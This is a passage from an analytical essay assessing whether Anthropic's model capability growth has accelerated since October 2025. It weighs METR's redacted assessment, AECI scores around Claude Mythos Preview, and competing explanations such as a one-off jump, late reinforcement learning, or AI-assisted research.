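By January 2026, that position was much harder to defend. On METR's old tasks, which were all that Cotra had at the time, growth was 1.86 doublings a year since 2019 and 3.35 since 2024. Her median forecast implied 2.05, which amounts to a weight of only about 0.13 on the recent rate. In the earlier example, the right weight after two fast years was 0.75 if random scatter was the only concern, and 0.35 if a single temporary cause might have lasted both years. Those weights would have produced medians of about 49 and 31 hours. She was right to move toward the recent rate but moved too little, even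 allowing for a temporary cause.

Forecasters who assumed that deviations fade were right to discount the most extreme figures. An eight-hour horizon did not arrive by August 2025, and the 45.5-day doubling time of early 2026 did not last. But the same assumption led them to expect the moderate underlying acceleration to fade, and it continued for more than two years.

That acceleration may still have a temporary cause, but this explanation has become less convincing. Estimates of reinforcement-learning scaling implied a slowdown around mid-2026, but METR's November figure does not show one. Even if growth returns to one doubling every seven months, the fast period has already lasted long enough to make a two-year forecast based on the old rate badly wrong.

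## Anthropic's models since October 2025: a live case

The 2024 acceleration has lasted for more than two years. A more recent one is harder to judge, because it began only about a year ago and concerns a single company. METR estimates that capability scores for Anthropic's models have risen almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before. It suspects that most of the current speedup comes from AI helping with Anthropic's research. Other analysts attribute the same scores to one unusually strong model, or to a training method that Anthropic began using later than OpenAI did.

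### Anthropic's version of the ECI

Anthropic's index, AECI, uses the same statistical method as Epoch AI's ECI but a different dataset. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. The public index combines 41 benchmarks. AECI also includes Epoch AI's public data, but few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised the system card (technical report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview to distinguish its "internal fork of ECI" from the public leaderboard.

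Todd could not get a clear explanation of how the indices differ. His best guess is that AECI contains more programming tasks and more agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of the ECI. If he is right, AECI will rise faster than the ECI whenever models improve faster at programming than at mathematics.

Todd also heard that Anthropic had fixed its scale with the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. This would matter little for measuring acceleration, because Anthropic fits a line in two pieces and divides the second slope by the first, and shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change that ratio. A gradual change in the mix of benchmarks could change it, but outsiders can't check for one because most of the benchmarks are private.

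### Six months of progress in two

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.6 on AECI by about as much as Anthropic's models had normally gained in six months.

The size of the acceleration depended heavily on where the second segment of the line began. If it began at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.9-fold. If it began at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.3-fold. The 4.3-fold figure came from two months of data and depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it did not know whether the change of slope would continue with later models.

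Outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161 on the public index, the ECI, roughly on the industry's trend. One of Todd's readers pointed out that the estimate was converted from Anthropic's AECI scores, so it was not evidence of the conflict Todd saw between the two indices. The two charts differed because one compared the model with Anthropic's earlier models and the other compared it with the whole industry's. Opus 4.5 had scored 150 on the ECI in November 2025, and the record a few weeks later was 155.1, so Anthropic had been about five points behind. A model that closed that gap would be far above Anthropic's own trend but close to the industry's.

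*How good is Mythos?* used outside benchmarks and found a smaller lead. Across many high-quality benchmarks, Mythos Preview was on average a month or two ahead of the trend. Its largest lead was about three months, on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, though the model may have memorised some of the answers.

Todd considered four explanations:

- **A fluke or a catch-up.** One model can be unusually good by chance, and Anthropic had been behind on the ECI.
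- **An unusually large training run.** Mythos cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. A jump in size brings future gains forward, but a company can't repeat it every two months.
- **General agentic skill.** A model that learns to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks of work might then manage several months of work too. Growth on agentic benchmarks would keep speeding up.
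- **AI speeding up research.** Anthropic's models might have made its researchers so productive that progress was three times as fast.

He thought the first two were the most plausible. A reader objected to the third, arguing that being able to finish a task of several weeks does not make a junior programmer as good as a senior one at guiding a large project for years.

Todd argued against the fourth on the grounds that the help from AI was too small. In an informal survey, Anthropic's staff had estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive (the geometric mean of their answers). In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt called it very unlikely that the company's models were as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. Todd cited Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times instead. Because research also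 needs computing power, Todd thought that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

Mythos Preview also came too late to have caused its own improvement. Its developers had mostly worked with earlier models, and Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, had an AECI score in line with the old trend. A forecaster in April therefore had good reason to suspect a one-time jump, and could learn little more until later models were released.

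### What METR could see

METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's own list, which adds measures of pre-training and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.)

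METR's access was limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR relied on scores Anthropic had recorded.

Anthropic could also redact anything that was not public. METR wrote that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying the information could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists the main categories of redacted evidence as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material.

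So readers can examine the AECI chart but not most of the evidence that persuaded METR. The hidden evidence wasn't conclusive either, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it noted that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

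### The estimates

METR fitted trend lines to AECI scores for Anthropic's released and unreleased models. Since October 2025, growth has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scores have risen by about 29 points a year over that period, which implies about 15 points a year before it.

Random scatter is unlikely to explain the estimated acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate is about four standard errors above 1, which exceeds the threshold of 2.97 that would apply to a long series if METR had searched for the date of the change. But the interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. With other analysis choices, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9.

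When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's relative progress look smaller than it is.

A gap like this would also appear if Anthropic were catching up with its competitors. On the public ECI, Anthropic's best score rose by 12.5 points between Opus 4.5 in November and Claude Fable 5 in June, a pace of about 23 points a year. The industry's record rose more slowly over nearly the same period, at about 15 points a year, because OpenAI had started from a higher level. Anthropic's progress could therefore have really accelerated without the frontier speeding up by as much.

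METR's overall judgement, which is separate from the AECI estimate, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the confidence interval because METR also allowed for errors in the index and drew on the redacted evidence.

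Press coverage tended to merge the two. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's figure applies only to tasks with clear instructions and answers, and METR is unsure how well it carries over to other work.

The uncertainty also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models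 of mid-July were low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. If the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, no measurement can show whether it is just below or just above two.

### Why METR ruled out training compute

The old slope already includes the gains from growing training compute, so compute could explain an acceleration only if it had begun to grow faster. METR had the company's internal compute data and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stresses this finding because it removes the most obvious explanation other than AI assistance.

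It doesn't fully rule out Todd's second explanation. Suppose a company's compute grows fivefold a year, and it puts all of a year's growth into one model while keeping its other models about the same size. The company's compute has not grown any faster, but that model will be well ahead of the others. A large training run could therefore have caused a jump at Mythos, but it could not have kept the slope at twice its former value.

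### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI would be adding 0.8 times the old rate, and Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. At the bottom of METR's range, where progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, AI would be adding about a quarter of the old rate.

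METR said it had no decisive evidence for the 80%, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. In informal polls, some put the speed-up as high as twelvefold, but METR gave these answers little weight because respondents had not thought about them for long. METR believes that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI now sustains most of it.

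The main difficulty with this account is the amount of help it requires. Cotra did not take part in her METR colleagues' assessment or see the unredacted report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the idea that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If c is the growth from compute and a is the growth from algorithms, total growth is c + a. To double the total while c stays the same, algorithmic growth must rise to

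2(c + a) − c = c + 2a.

Algorithmic growth has to triple if algorithms and compute contributed equally at first, or rise 2.5-fold if algorithms contributed twice as much.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so progress in algorithms grows only with the square root of labour. Tripling algorithmic progress then requires nine times as much labour. Given uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, she gets a range of four- to ninefold. She raises this to about tenfold for the present, because faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

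The tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold figure from the staff polls, but the match is weak evidence because METR's range is wide enough to fit almost any survey result. With equal initial contributions, an overall speed-up of 1.3 would need only 2.6 times the labour, while a speed-up of 3 would need 25 times.

Output figures give some independent support. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a July note, Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagreed. In Cotra's model, even doubling researchers' output would raise overall progress by only about 20%, so the code figures don't establish that AI could have doubled overall progress.

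According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate for October is well above that, so either AI became useful much faster than he expected or something else contributed more than METR thinks.

### A jump at Mythos, then the old pace

If Mythos was a one-off gain, Anthropic's scores jumped in April 2026 and have since grown at the same slow rate as before. A straight line fitted to the whole year's scores would still be too steep. Making six months of progress in two put the scores four months ahead, or about 5 points at the old rate. Mythos Preview came out almost exactly halfway through the year, so by the level-shift formula those 5 points would make growth look 1.5 times as fast as it was. If the new line had to start where the old one ended, growth would look 1.4 times as fast.

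A jump of this size therefore accounts for much, but not all, of METR's 1.9. The full figure would have required a jump of about 9 to 12 points, equivalent to seven to ten months of earlier progress.

Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support a jump followed by a return to the old rate, though he always doubted it. He argues that the unreleased models rule it out. At the old rate, Anthropic's best score would have risen by only about 8 points between Mythos Preview and the end of October, which is too slow to fit the newer internal models. The estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 as Anthropic added recent models, including internal ones.

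However, dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points differently. At 29 points a year, that difference is about three weeks of progress. Each pair may be versions of the same underlying model. If so, the case against a simple jump depends mainly on the two strongest unreleased models, Model 3 and Model 4. Errors in these two affect the slope most because they come at the end of the period.

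The choice of dates also affects the trend. METR dated an unreleased model by the day when most employees gained access to it. If public models are dated by release, the unreleased ones will appear slightly too early by comparison, and each month of difference corresponds to 2.4 points at the new pace. Using internal access dates for all the models would remove this mismatch. A record of the compute used for each model would show whether Mythos got an unusually large share.

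### A jump and a smaller change of slope

dprkay suspected that both things had happened. Mythos was a substantial jump, and Anthropic's researchers then made faster progress by using it. Leaving out the smaller Sonnet models, dprkay fitted one line before Mythos and another after it, without requiring them to meet. The second line was 1.63 times as steep as the first.

A new model can't speed up research on the day it arrives, because researchers need time to learn to use it and the models they build with it take time to train. dprkay therefore also tried starting the faster growth ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which gave a slope ratio of 1.69. Without a delay, AI assistance would have had to start speeding up research earlier, perhaps with Opus 4.5.

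Excluding Mythos, the recent Opus models' scores rise by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points for the Mythos line. The two rates can't both continue for long, because the smaller Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos ones. dprkay's explanation is that Anthropic can now use Mythos to train Opus models, which lets them catch up. This is only a partial explanation, since Opus 5.5 and Model 3 are already close to the Mythos line.

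dprkay also found it hard to reconcile the scores with METR's finding on compute. If better algorithms had made Mythos Preview so strong, Opus 4.7 should have benefited from them too. One possibility is that Mythos Preview was on the long-run compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. METR's statement would then be correct, and the jump in April would still come largely from size.

After trying these versions, dprkay concluded that METR was right about the present pace, but that the doubling was recent and the acceleration had been closer to 1.5x for much of 2026. If so, a forecaster who averaged over the year would get a lower growth rate than METR's, and growth would still have been speeding up at the end of the year.

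This interpretation fits the chart well partly because it is more flexible. It adds a jump and sometimes a delay to the change of slope, and there is only half a year of data after Mythos to test it against. dprkay acknowledges that the pattern might be noise that happens to match expectations. Anthropic's redacted estimates of algorithmic progress might show whether progress sped up before researchers had Mythos or only afterwards.

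### One speed-up per company

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's growth roughly doubled but thinks the cause is old. The writer made this argument after METR's assessment, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread started two years earlier.

Scores on the public ECI began rising faster in 2024 because of OpenAI. Its models started improving about twice as fast, overtook the others and set most of the records, so the industry's trend came to follow OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their scores sped up in late 2025, much like OpenAI's had, with the slope suddenly doubling and the trend roughly straight before and after.

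nostalgebraist asks why these should have different causes. Most people attribute the first to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and nobody attributed it to coding agents, which were too weak in 2024. If AI assistance had caused a further doubling in 2025, one might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as it did before 2024. Instead, each company has had one doubling. Anthropic's slope was already slightly higher than OpenAI's before the breaks, so it is higher again now that both have happened.

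The frontier scores support this up to June 2026, when they were still rising at about the rate Epoch AI found after the 2024 break. But OpenAI held the record until June, so a change at Anthropic could hardly have shown up in the frontier scores before then.

METR attributes part of the late-2025 acceleration to something other than AI, which is compatible with the argument. According to dprkay, one Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favoured a non-AI factor as the explanation, but Anthropic redacted the factor. Two of the 11 researchers quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the largest factor.

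The two breaks are similar in size, but both estimates have wide intervals, so two unrelated accelerations could easily look equally large.

The timing is a larger problem, because Anthropic released its reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, about eight months before its growth sped up. OpenAI's growth sped up around the time of its first reasoning model, or slightly earlier. For nostalgebraist to be right, Anthropic must have trained reasoning models for most of a year before it used enough reinforcement learning to change the slope. That is possible, and outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning Anthropic used.

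METR has some of that information, including measures of reinforcement learning and the training compute used in each area, and it still judged that most of the current acceleration came from AI. Someone who trusts METR should therefore give nostalgebraist's explanation less weight than the public scores alone would justify. But METR's reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't check whether it considered and rejected a late start in reinforcement learning as an explanation.

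Davidson (2026) accepts both causes in *Updates from METR report*, a response to the assessment. He thinks progress became easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, and that AI also increased the amount of research labour. Compute growth had not accelerated, so if the extra labour did cause a doubling, a shortage of compute for experiments can't yet have been a severe constraint. He adds that anyone who doubts AI's contribution should conclude that ordinary research now produces more than it used to, since the faster progress still needs an explanation.

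Data from OpenAI provide a partial test of whether AI assistance nearly doubled progress at Anthropic. If it did, a rival with almost equally good models should have gained something similar. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's November report on its own research counts against METR's conclusion for this reason. OpenAI researchers' use of AI had risen by about 900% since July, and they were changing far more code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

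This objection is fair but not decisive. Limited compute would restrict the number of experiments even if AI helped researchers choose and analyse them better. OpenAI's agents may also help in different ways from Anthropic's. OpenAI's own benchmark scores would be more useful evidence. On nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI had its speed-up in 2024 and should not get another from reinforcement learning, whereas AI assistance should raise its growth rate again.

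### What the next year of scores could show

The table gives the AECI gain each explanation implies for October 2026 to October 2027, based on an old rate of about 15 points a year.

| Explanation | Expected gain | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One jump at Mythos, then the old pace | 15 points | Growth that stays well above 15 |
| A jump and a slope 1.63 times as steep | 25 points | A return to 15, or growth well above 29 |
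| Reinforcement learning that arrived late | 29 points | A second acceleration at Anthropic or OpenAI |
| AI speeding up research | 29 points or more | A slowdown while AI takes on more of the research |

Another year should be enough to test the first explanation. If Anthropic produces ten evenly spaced models in that time and their scores scatter by 2.5 points around the trend, the standard error of the slope will be about 2.5 points a year. The old rate and METR's rate differ by more than five standard errors, but dprkay's 25 points a year and METR's 29 differ by only 1.6 standard errors. Those two could easily remain indistinguishable until 2028.

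Steady growth at 29 points would fit both of the last two explanations. OpenAI's faster growth after its break in 2024 followed a roughly straight line, so a late start in reinforcement learning could produce a straight line at Anthropic too. AI assistance might also produce one, because in Cotra's model discoveries get harder as research speeds up, and AI has to help more and more just to keep growth at its new rate. If the help grows faster than the difficulty, growth will speed up again, which a single late speed-up from reinforcement learning would not explain.

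A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and may understate later gains. It could also mean that Anthropic had little room left to expand reinforcement learning, which dprkay thinks already uses a very high share of training compute. Anthropic's records of how much reinforcement learning went into each model since 2024 would help distinguish these explanations without waiting for another year of scores.
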